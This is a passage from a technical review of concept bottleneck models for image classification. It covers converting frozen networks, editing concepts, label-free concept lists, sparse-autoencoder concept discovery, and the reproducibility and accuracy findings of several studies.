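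They deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average, in about 34 seconds. The table shows average accuracy on the affected class for their deletions, random deletions, fine-tuning, and a greedy procedure that used the test images to pick the most helpful deletion at each step.

| | Before editing | Random | Volunteers | Greedy | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
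| Converted, with residual | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the gains were similar without the residual (9.9 points) and with it (9.4 points). This may be because these models used the larger set of concepts from text. If the concepts explain more of the task, the residual has less to learn and may carry less information about the misleading concept.

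In the study, accuracy over all five classes without the residual rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, averaged over the nine scenarios. A gain of 9.9 points on one of the five classes would by itself add about 2 points, so the edits barely affected the other four.

### An attempt to reproduce the results

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the main experiments. They generally confirmed that conversion preserves performance and can work without a labelled concept dataset, but they could not reproduce the benefits of global editing.

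In their version of the MetaShift experiment, deleting the misleading concept changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and rescaling didn't help. Their models started out about 20 points more accurate than those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so there may have been less to fix. Alternatively, the accuracy figure may cover all five classes, but a gain of 9.3 points on one class would still have raised it by nearly 2 points, about a hundred times the change they measured.

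Their user study went worse. Users' deletions lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly more than random deletions did (to 74.1%). The greedy procedure, which is supposed to pick the most helpful deletions, also lowered it, to 74.7%. Almost any deletion seems to have harmed these models, whereas random deletions lowered accuracy by only about 2 points in the original study. Perhaps the models had not learned to depend on a misleading concept.

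Midavaine and colleagues complained of missing details and code, and the original paper describes its own editing experiment inconsistently. The main text names a ResNet-50 as the backbone, but an appendix names a ResNet-18. One appendix gives 50 training images per class and another gives 100. The reproduction code, published as *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tests six scenarios instead of ten and uses CLIP's ResNet-50. The failure therefore suggests that editing works only under some conditions, which nobody has yet identified, but it doesn't prove that the original results were wrong. Yuksekgonul has since recommended the reproduction study to users of the original code.

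Midavaine and colleagues also converted AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to sound. With text concepts, accuracy on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city noises, fell from 61.3% to 55.8%, and adding a residual raised it to 60.3%. On ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 28.0%, and the residual did not improve it. The ESC-50 result is a clear failure, although they count the audio results as support for the method. If the original output layer was linear, a residual should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, so something may have gone wrong in training the residual.

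Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, follow deletion with retraining. After an expert removes the unwanted concepts, their method uses that choice to label individual training images, then retrains the model with standard techniques for reducing bias. They report that this works significantly better than earlier retraining methods, including on post-hoc bottlenecks. However, it requires training data, so it loses the main convenience of editing the weights directly.

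## Label-free conversion: concepts written and labelled by other models

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conversion needs example pictures of each concept unless the backbone is CLIP, whose text encoder can supply the concept vectors. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement for any image network. A language model writes the list of concepts and CLIP scores the training images against it, so the only labels people need to provide are the task's own classes. The researchers believe theirs was the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

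### Writing and filtering the list

For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They run each prompt twice and pool the answers. Five filters then remove unsuitable concepts. The table shows how the filters reduced a list for CIFAR-10 from 177 concepts to 142.

| Concepts removed | Cut-off | Examples | Concepts left |
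|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "animal" | 164 |
| Too close to another concept | text similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Apparently absent from the training images | average of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "legs" | 147 |
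| Badly reproduced by the projection | similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of horses, deer and dogs, so legs almost certainly appear in it. A low CLIP score for "legs" may just mean that CLIP responds weakly to the word or to such small photographs.

The filters hardly change accuracy, which was 86.3% on CIFAR-10 with all of them and 86.6% with none. But they make the explanations less circular. Without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car".

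### Fitting the projection to CLIP's scores

For each training image and concept, CLIP gives a score, the inner product of the image's embedding and the phrase's embedding. The projection multiplies the backbone's own embedding by a matrix *W<sub>c</sub>*, which has one row for each of the *M* concepts. Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the list of outputs for concept *j* over all the training images, and *P<sub>j</sub>* the list of CLIP's scores for the same concept. Training minimises

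$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot \bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert_2\,\lVert \bar P_j^{\,3}\rVert_2}$$

The bars stand for rescaling each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to every entry. Each term is a cosine similarity, so it reaches 1 when the two lists match perfectly.

Cubing gives extreme images much more weight. An image that scores 3 on both rescaled lists adds 729 to the numerator, while one that scores 1 on both adds 1. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1. Rescaling discards the absolute size of CLIP's scores, so the projection learns how images compare with each other on a concept, and no particular value means the concept is present.

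After fitting the projection, the researchers no longer need CLIP. They train a head with the same kind of sparsity penalty that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, adjusted to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. A full run takes at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

### Accuracy with 4,500 concepts

The table compares each converted model with an ordinary output layer on the same frozen backbone. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

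| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary output layer | Sparse ordinary layer | Label-free, sparse head | Label-free, dense head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

On ImageNet, the conversion lost 4.2 points, about half of that from making the head sparse. On three datasets it did better than a sparse layer placed directly on the backbone. A likely reason is that each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's activations, so thirty concept scores can draw on the whole embedding, unlike thirty single activations.

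The ImageNet backbone is a ResNet-50 with a 2,048-dimensional embedding. The concept layer has 4,505 concepts, more than twice the width of its input, so it acts as a bottleneck only because the head is sparse. An accuracy of 72% is therefore not good evidence that the concepts are right.

Oikarinen and colleagues also edited the ImageNet head by hand. For example, when the model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, they increased the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and reduced it for crickets. Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 others wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They kept edits that helped on those same images, so the gain on new images is probably smaller.

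### Regenerating the list

GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers generated a second list of concepts for ImageNet and repeated the conversion. After filtering, 4,380 concepts remained. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list, but the explanations changed. For one randomly chosen image, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models but contributed different amounts. The two models' concepts and weights also differed more generally.

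Each explanation is correct about its own model, but the explanations differ even though the models share a backbone, so neither can be taken to explain the original classifier. Wipes and toiletries tend to appear together, so a sparse head can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on accuracy. An auditor may find no suspicious concept in an explanation only because GPT-3 did not list it on that run. However, Oikarinen and colleagues showed just two images, so it is unclear how much explanations usually change.

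### Checking that a concept is visible

CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so a concept can score highly without appearing in the image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found in *VLG-CBM* that the concepts used to explain the predictions of earlier bottleneck models often did not match the image. The label-free models included some concepts that no image can show, such as "loud music".

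They replace CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. For each training image, they give the detector the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. A concept gets the label 1 if the detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. They remove concepts that never get a box. They then train the projection to predict these labels, sometimes from a crop of the box alone, and fit a sparse head as before.

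The labels depend on the class as well as the picture, because the detector only looks for concepts on the list for the image's true class. Suppose the language model lists "white throat" for one sparrow species but not for another that also has a white throat. Every photograph of the second species gets a 0 for "white throat", even when the throat is clearly visible. If a concept is on the list for only one species, its unit learns to detect that species rather than the concept. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, identify this as a remaining source of leakage in VLG-CBM. It resembles the problem with the species lists in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment.

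### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues also proved that random concept vectors can replace meaningful ones if there are enough of them. Take any linear score on an embedding of *d* activations, with weights *w*, and approximate it using *k* random directions. The expected squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

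where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. With 512 activations, 256 random directions halve the bound, and 512 eliminate the error.

A high accuracy may therefore reflect the number of concepts rather than their quality. To control for this, the researchers define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of nonzero weights per class. For *C* classes, *k* concepts and head weights *W*,

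$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\}$$

If three classes use 3, 5 and 7 concepts, the NEC is the average, 5. Accuracies are comparable only at the same NEC, because a model with more weights per class can recover more of the embedding. The label-free model classified 72.0% of ImageNet images correctly with about 30 concepts per class, but only 60.3% with 5 in Srivastava and colleagues' tests. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also uses NEC but compares methods at about 30, so its accuracies are not comparable with results at 5.

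The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, in percent. The random model has a concept layer with random, untrained weights.

| Dataset | Random | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| CUB | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |

VLG-CBM did best on all four datasets, and on CUB it came within a point of the ordinary classifier. But random concepts also did well on CUB, beating the label-free model by 15 points, with a ResNet-18 backbone already trained to identify these birds. With CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, random concepts reached only 25.4%. A low NEC is thus a weak safeguard when the backbone has already separated the classes.

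VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB hardly depended on the NEC. It was 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and averaged 75.82% over six settings from 5 to 30. Good concepts could explain this, but so could units that detect individual species.

A low NEC makes explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions on CUB changed. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM trained at an NEC of 5, which its design nearly guarantees, but 49% changed for the label-free model with its usual head. A chart of the label-free model's top five concepts therefore often leaves out weights that decided the answer.

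The NEC is an average over classes, so it does not show how many concepts contributed to a particular prediction. De Santis and colleagues propose a version that counts them for each prediction. The NEC also does not measure whether the concepts are correct. *Clarity* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of sparsity, task accuracy and precision (the share of active concepts that are really present), so one low value pulls down the whole score.

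### Inheriting the labeller's errors

The projection learns to reproduce the labelling model's output, including its mistakes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured those mistakes on three datasets with human labels: CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities with attributes such as hair colour) and Shapes3d (synthetic scenes of coloured objects). They also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The table gives average precision and recall, in percent. Precision falls when a model marks concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses ones that are present.

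| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Grounding DINO did very well on birds but poorly elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues' own check on CUB found 72% precision and 97% recall, so even the good result depends on the measure used. The scores on Shapes3d are very low for concepts as simple as colour and shape. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic scenes are too different from the images these models learned from.

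Human raters were more positive about the label-free ImageNet model. Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten highest-scoring images for each of the 4,505 concepts, and workers agreed that the name fitted in 76% of ratings. The figure was 65% for the backbone's own activations, with names generated using CLIP. But this tests only the images with the most extreme scores, which the cubed loss also emphasises, so a unit could pass and still be wrong about most images.

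Wrong concepts can also affect how people use a model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants. The results suggest that inaccurate concept detection may undermine trust, although the models in these studies learned from human labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues later measured how systematic label errors harm a conversion. For medical images and other specialised data, Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend methods that use human concept labels where these exist.

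### Adding a few human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, look for a compromise in which experts label a small sample. They keep a frozen image encoder, such as CLIP's, and fit a Gaussian process for each concept. This is a statistical model that scores a new image mainly from the labelled images with similar embeddings. The influence of a labelled image with embedding *z′* on a new one with embedding *z* depends on

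$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where *α* sets the scale and *ρ* sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which the researchers use to choose the concepts that experts should label next. A linear head then learns the task from the concept scores of all the training images.

The table gives F1 scores for concepts and then for the task. Every method used the same list of concepts on each dataset. The third column of results is for the new method with CLIP embeddings, and the last is for an ordinary bottleneck trained with human labels on every image.

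| Dataset | Label-free | VLG-CBM | 340 labelled images | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.57 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.77 / 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
| CUB | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.69 |

Results on CelebA show that a model's task accuracy is a poor measure of how accurate its concepts are. The task was to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. The label-free model did this almost perfectly, and better than the bottleneck trained on human labels, but its concepts were much less accurate.

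With 340 labelled images, concept scores improved on every dataset. The method takes only image embeddings from CLIP, so it replaces the surrogate labels rather than correcting them. Embeddings from DINOv3, a self-supervised image network, worked about as well or better in most cases. With these embeddings, linear probes fitted to human labels matched or beat the Gaussian process on CelebA and skin lesions, so much of the improvement probably comes from the human labels.

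Those labels are not negligible on CUB. Labelling all 112 concepts on 340 photographs takes 38,080 annotations, over three times as many as Yuksekgonul and colleagues' conversion used. A random sample of 340 photographs would also include about 160 of the 200 species. If the labels follow the usual practice of giving every bird of a species the same list of concepts, the sample contains most of the lists, and the Gaussian process only has to match each new bird to a similar labelled bird.

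## Conversion with concepts found in the network's own features

Label-free conversion starts with a list of words and then looks for them in the network. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models proposed concepts that the images don't show, such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Several newer methods reverse the order by first finding the features a frozen network already has and then naming them.

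Taking concepts from the network's own features should give concepts that the network can detect, without anyone having to fix a list in advance. The features may even include concepts that experts have never named. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) introduced the approach of finding CLIP's features before naming them. It finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, names each one with the closest entry in a large vocabulary, and trains a linear head on the features. The naming step relies on CLIP's text encoder, so it doesn't work with other backbones.

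### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A single activation in an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these into individual features. In the version De Santis and colleagues use, an encoder turns the embedding *a* into feature activations *h*, and a decoder turns these into a rebuilt embedding *â*:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

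ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either inactive or active to some degree. Over *N* images, training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h_i \rVert_1 \Big)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and the second penalises the total activation of the features.

Suppose an embedding has two activations and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the embedding (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ with the first two directions and 5λ with the third, so the loss is lower with a single active feature. If the embeddings of pictures of striped things tend to lie in the direction (0.6, 0.8), "striped" can become one feature instead of a mixture of two. An autoencoder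 can therefore have more features than the embedding has activations, as long as few are active at once.

For ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50. An average image activated about 39 of the features. For the bird and skin lesion datasets, they used only 512 features, no more than the number of activations. No single configuration worked for all three datasets, and they chose the settings partly by looking at the images that activated each feature.

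They then removed features that were rarely or never active. The ImageNet classifier kept about 97% of its accuracy when run on embeddings rebuilt from the remaining features.

### Naming a feature and labelling it again

To name a feature, De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1 the ten images that activate it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten images that don't activate it. Half of the second group are random and half closely resemble the activating images. If the first group showed birds with red crowns and the second included similar birds without them, "red crown" would fit better than "bird". The researchers tell GPT-4.1 not to use class names, and they merge concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.

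The highlighting can mislead the language model. It named some concepts for moles after skin tone, probably because the highlighted region was the skin around the mole.

De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept, about half of which activate the feature. They then fit a new projection from the frozen embedding to these labels, instead of using the feature's activation as the concept score, and fit a sparse head on top. Each unit therefore learns to predict GPT-4.1's labels for the name, even where they differ from the original feature. This makes the name more accurate but weakens the claim that the concepts are the network's own.

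Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. GPT-4.1 labels images in grids of 25, which is cheaper than labelling them one at a time. In a test on CUB, its labels matched the crowdworkers' labels 69% of the time with grids and 74% with single images. The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, so neither figure is a good measure of GPT-4.1's accuracy.

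On held-out bird images, the new units predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an AUC of 0.90. A version of VLG-CBM that checks every image for every concept scored 0.62 on its own labels. The backbone can evidently detect the discovered concepts more easily than the concepts the language model listed, although some of the difference may come from the labelling models.

### Five concepts per prediction, on average

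De Santis and colleagues limit the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, they count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is the average of these counts. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the four largest add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is 4.

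This limit is looser than the five concepts per prediction that MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes. Five is an average, and the smaller contributions still count towards the score. The average also includes every class the model doesn't predict, so the predicted class may depend on more than five concepts.

The table gives accuracy in percent at an NCC of 5. The results for *Discover-then-Name* are from the better of two CLIP backbones, and the other methods all use the same backbone on each dataset.

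| | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconverted network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, all concepts checked on all images | 69.1 | 64.6 | – |
| Label-free | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Concepts in De Santis and colleagues' model | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

Their conversion did better than the others but still lost 3 to 7 points. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models still outperform theirs.

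To test how much this accuracy depends on the concepts' meanings, the researchers replaced the CUB concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and repeated the labelling. The original VLG-CBM, which looks for each concept only in images of certain classes, came close to the unconverted network's accuracy with one or two nonsense concepts per prediction. In De Santis and colleagues' own model, real concepts did better than nonsense ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. Even with few concepts, nonsense ones did much better than guessing, so the limit of five reduces leakage without eliminating it.

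### Choosing concepts that rebuild the embedding

De Santis and colleagues keep nearly every feature that is active often enough. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) choose a smaller set by testing how well it can rebuild CLIP's image embeddings. They call their method PCBM-ReD.

They also begin with a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, one model describes the 20 images that activate it most, and a second turns the descriptions into candidate phrases. The second model also scores each phrase from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful it is, and the researchers keep those scoring above 6. They then add phrases one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error in

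$$\min_{S} \sum_{i} \min_{\beta_i} \Big\lVert I_i - \sum_{j \in S} \beta_{ij}\, t_j \Big\rVert^2$$

Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of image *i*, *t<sub>j</sub>* is CLIP's text embedding of phrase *j*, and *S* is the set of chosen phrases. The coefficients β are the concept scores. The researchers train a linear head on the part of the image embedding that the phrases can rebuild and discard the remainder. They use the autoencoder only to find candidate phrases, and the final concept vectors are the text embeddings *t<sub>j</sub>*.

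The converted model averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP. It was slightly better on ImageNet (84.48% against 83.90%) and worse on HAM10000, the skin-lesion dataset (81.39% against 83.18%). The comparison is not exact, because the ordinary classifier used CLIP's embedding from before its projection into the space shared with text.

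In a separate test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, average accuracy barely improved beyond about 300 concepts, and 50 were enough for reasonable accuracy. But when Gong and colleagues tuned how many concepts to use for each image, they searched only from 650 upwards. CLIP's shared space has only 768 dimensions in the model they used, so the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right. Their selection method's advantage over randomly chosen phrases was also most noticeable with few concepts.

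The coefficients are also hard to interpret individually, because each depends on which other phrases are in the set. For example, the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and the image embedding (0.6, 0.8) all have length 1, and the image's cosine similarity to the first concept is 0.6. But rebuilding the image embedding from the two concepts takes −0.47 of the first and 1.33 of the second. A person reading these coefficients might conclude that the first concept was absent, although the image resembles it fairly closely.

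Some of the explanations Gong and colleagues present are odd. The top concepts for a Tibetan terrier include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", and those for the passion flower include "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", which names the plant's own genus. In a study, 39 volunteers generally rated the explanations higher than those from an earlier method based on language-model lists, but they rated the explanations for food lower. Gong and colleagues suggest that image models have difficulty describing processed ingredients without naming the dish.

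### Adding concepts where a teacher disagrees

Rebuilding the whole embedding can require concepts that are irrelevant to the task. *AnyBottle* instead chooses features that help reproduce the output of a teacher, an ordinary two-layer classifier on the same frozen backbone.

Selection proceeds in rounds. Let *Y* be the teacher's outputs on all the images and *C<sub>S</sub>* the activations of the features chosen so far, plus a constant column. A least-squares fit gives weights *Ŵ* and leaves a residual *R*, the part of the teacher's output that the chosen features don't explain. Each candidate feature *j*, with activations *c<sub>j</sub>*, gets a score *s<sub>j</sub>*:

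$$R = Y - C_S \hat W, \qquad s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert_2}{\lVert c_j \rVert_2}$$

Suppose the residual for one class on four images is (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with activations (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 4/√2, or about 2.83, while one with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4/2, or 2. The method adds the first feature because it explains the disagreement better, then refits.

After the first round, the method takes the images with the largest residuals and finds patches that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck. Candidates must also be active in those patches. In one round on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, this added a toothed-chain feature that improved recognition of chainsaws.

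The table compares each bottleneck with its teacher on the six image datasets and two text datasets. Accuracy here gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Task | Concepts | Difference from teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 dissimilar classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 vehicles and machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 | 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
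| Flowers-102 | 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 | 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |
| AG News | 4 news topics | 94 | −0.2 |
| PubMed-20k | 5 roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 100 | 0.0 |

These losses are small for such short lists, but careful selection seems to matter more for the length of the list than for accuracy. With randomly chosen features, the bottlenecks needed an average of 231 concepts on the image datasets instead of 145. Accuracy stayed within a point of the full method's on every image dataset except the skin lesions, where random selection fell 11.7 points short of the teacher.

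Classifying skin lesions also required a better set of features. The autoencoder had been trained on ordinary web images, and with its original features the bottleneck was 12.4 points less accurate than the teacher. The gap fell to 2.2 points after the autoencoder was fine-tuned so that the teacher gave nearly the same answers on rebuilt embeddings as on the originals. The backbone stayed frozen, but the discovered features then depended partly on the teacher.

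A poor teacher limits the method. In another test on AG News, the teacher was a small language model that answered directly, without training for the task. The bottleneck reached 70.5% accuracy with 30 concepts, slightly better than this teacher, but a linear classifier on all the active features reached 88.3%. A bottleneck can also copy a good teacher's reliance on a misleading feature. The researchers hope people will notice this reliance more easily in a list of a few dozen concepts.

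The final head also works with only the first few concepts on the list, so prediction can stop once confidence is high enough. The head needed two concepts to recognise one photograph of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

An automated agent names the chosen features. It named one Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated the feature most seemed to show chainsaw handles. The feature responded consistently to mechanical fixtures with handles, so the name was too specific. Nobody has systematically checked the agent's names, and the researchers recommend human review before anyone uses them for important decisions. The researchers also disclose that they did not systematically test all of the code that AI agents wrote for the method and the baselines.

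### Whether an expert's concepts will appear

A dermatologist may want to know whether a lesion has a blue-whitish veil, but an autoencoder might not produce a feature for it. To study this problem, Rocchi and colleagues trained ordinary bottlenecks with concept supervision and compared the bottlenecks' concept vectors with autoencoder features from the same backbone.

This method treats the features as directions that can be added together but not subtracted. The vectors that can be built this way form a concept cone. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. A concept at (3, 4) lies inside it, but one at (3, −4) lies outside, and the closest point in the cone is (3, 0). The coverage score is the squared length of the vectors rebuilt from the features divided by that of the originals, which gives 9/25, or 0.36, for the second concept. The actual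 calculation also includes a penalty that favours using few features.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CUB, with an untrained autoencoder for comparison. *R²* measures how well a linear model predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from all the features together. For the last row, the researchers match each feature to the bottleneck concept it correlates with most. For each image, they then compare the concepts matched to the 20 most active features with the 20 most active concepts in the bottleneck.

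| | Trained autoencoder | Untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| *R²* | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on the most active concepts (F1) | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The untrained autoencoder has higher coverage because its random directions are widely scattered and so form a wide cone. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found human concepts. The high *R²* shows that the features together contain most of the information about the bottleneck's concepts, but the untrained autoencoder also reaches 0.85, which suggests that much of this information comes from the embedding itself. Training made a larger difference on ImageNet, where it raised *R²* from 0.32 to 0.71.

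The low agreement matters most to the dermatologist. The information about a veil may be present but spread over many features, none of which represents a veil on its own. The result also depends on the type of autoencoder, with coverage ranging from about 0.25 to 0.73 among six types that Rocchi and colleagues tested on the same bird network. They also note that small changes in training can produce very different features that reconstruct the embeddings equally well. An expert's concept might therefore appear in one run and be missing from the next, much as GPT-3's list of concepts changes when someone regenerates it.

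One solution is to reserve some units for concepts that people specify. CB-SAE, from researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego, does this by combining an autoencoder's discovered features with a bottleneck's predefined concepts. For the predefined part, someone must again decide in advance which concepts matter.

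## Correcting concepts in a network that has no concept layer

A person can correct a concept in a bottleneck, whether trained or converted, because the model has a unit for it. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) ask whether a network without a concept layer could accept the same corrections. For example, a doctor might disagree with an x-ray classifier about a single finding. She could override the diagnosis, but she may not know how much that finding should change it.

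A probe can read concepts from an ordinary network's activations, but Koh and colleagues objected that nobody knows how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes. Laguna and colleagues treat finding such an alteration as an optimisation problem.

### Editing the activations

They first fit a probe *q* that predicts the concepts from *z*, the activations of one layer, using a validation set with concept labels. When someone corrects a concept, they make a list *c′* that contains the corrected value and the probe's own predictions for the other concepts. They then look for new activations *z′* that are close to the original ones and from which the probe would predict *c′*:

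$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

*L<sub>C</sub>* is the concept loss and *d* is usually the Euclidean distance. A larger λ gives more weight to matching the corrected concepts and less to staying close to *z*. The remaining layers of the network, *g*, then compute the answer from *z′*.

Suppose the layer has two activations, (1, 2), and the probe for "fracture" has weights of 2 and −2. Its score is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%, but the radiologist can see a fracture. The gradient of the concept loss is the probe's error, 0.12 − 1, times its weights, or (−1.76, 1.76). The distance adds nothing to the first step, because the search starts at the original activations. With λ at 0.8, the value Laguna and colleagues used, and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

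$$(1, 2) - 0.1 \times 0.8 \times (-1.76,\ 1.76) = (1.14,\ 1.86)$$

The probe's probability rises to 19%. Further steps lead to about (1.56, 1.44), where the probability is 56%. Moving beyond that point would increase the distance by more than it reduces the concept loss. With λ at 3.2, the highest value tested, the final probability would be 89%.

If the later layers base their answer on the first activation, this edit changes the answer. If they use only the sum of the two activations, which is still 3, the edit has no effect. The probe works equally well on both networks, so its accuracy doesn't show whether corrections will help.

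Including the other predictions in *c′* partly addresses Koh and colleagues' objection, because the concept loss then penalises edits that disturb those concepts. But the loss protects only the concepts on the list, and only as well as the probe can measure them. Laguna and colleagues warn that if the probe is inaccurate, the edits are likely to be spurious and may make the network worse.

Edits can also produce activations that no real input would. On synthetic data, most edited activations stayed among the original ones when λ was 0.2, but many fell outside the usual range when λ was 0.4, half the value of 0.8 used in the main experiments.

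### Intervenability and fine-tuning

Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average amount by which corrections reduce the task loss *L<sub>Y</sub>*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(g(z), y) - L_Y(g(z'), y)\big]$$

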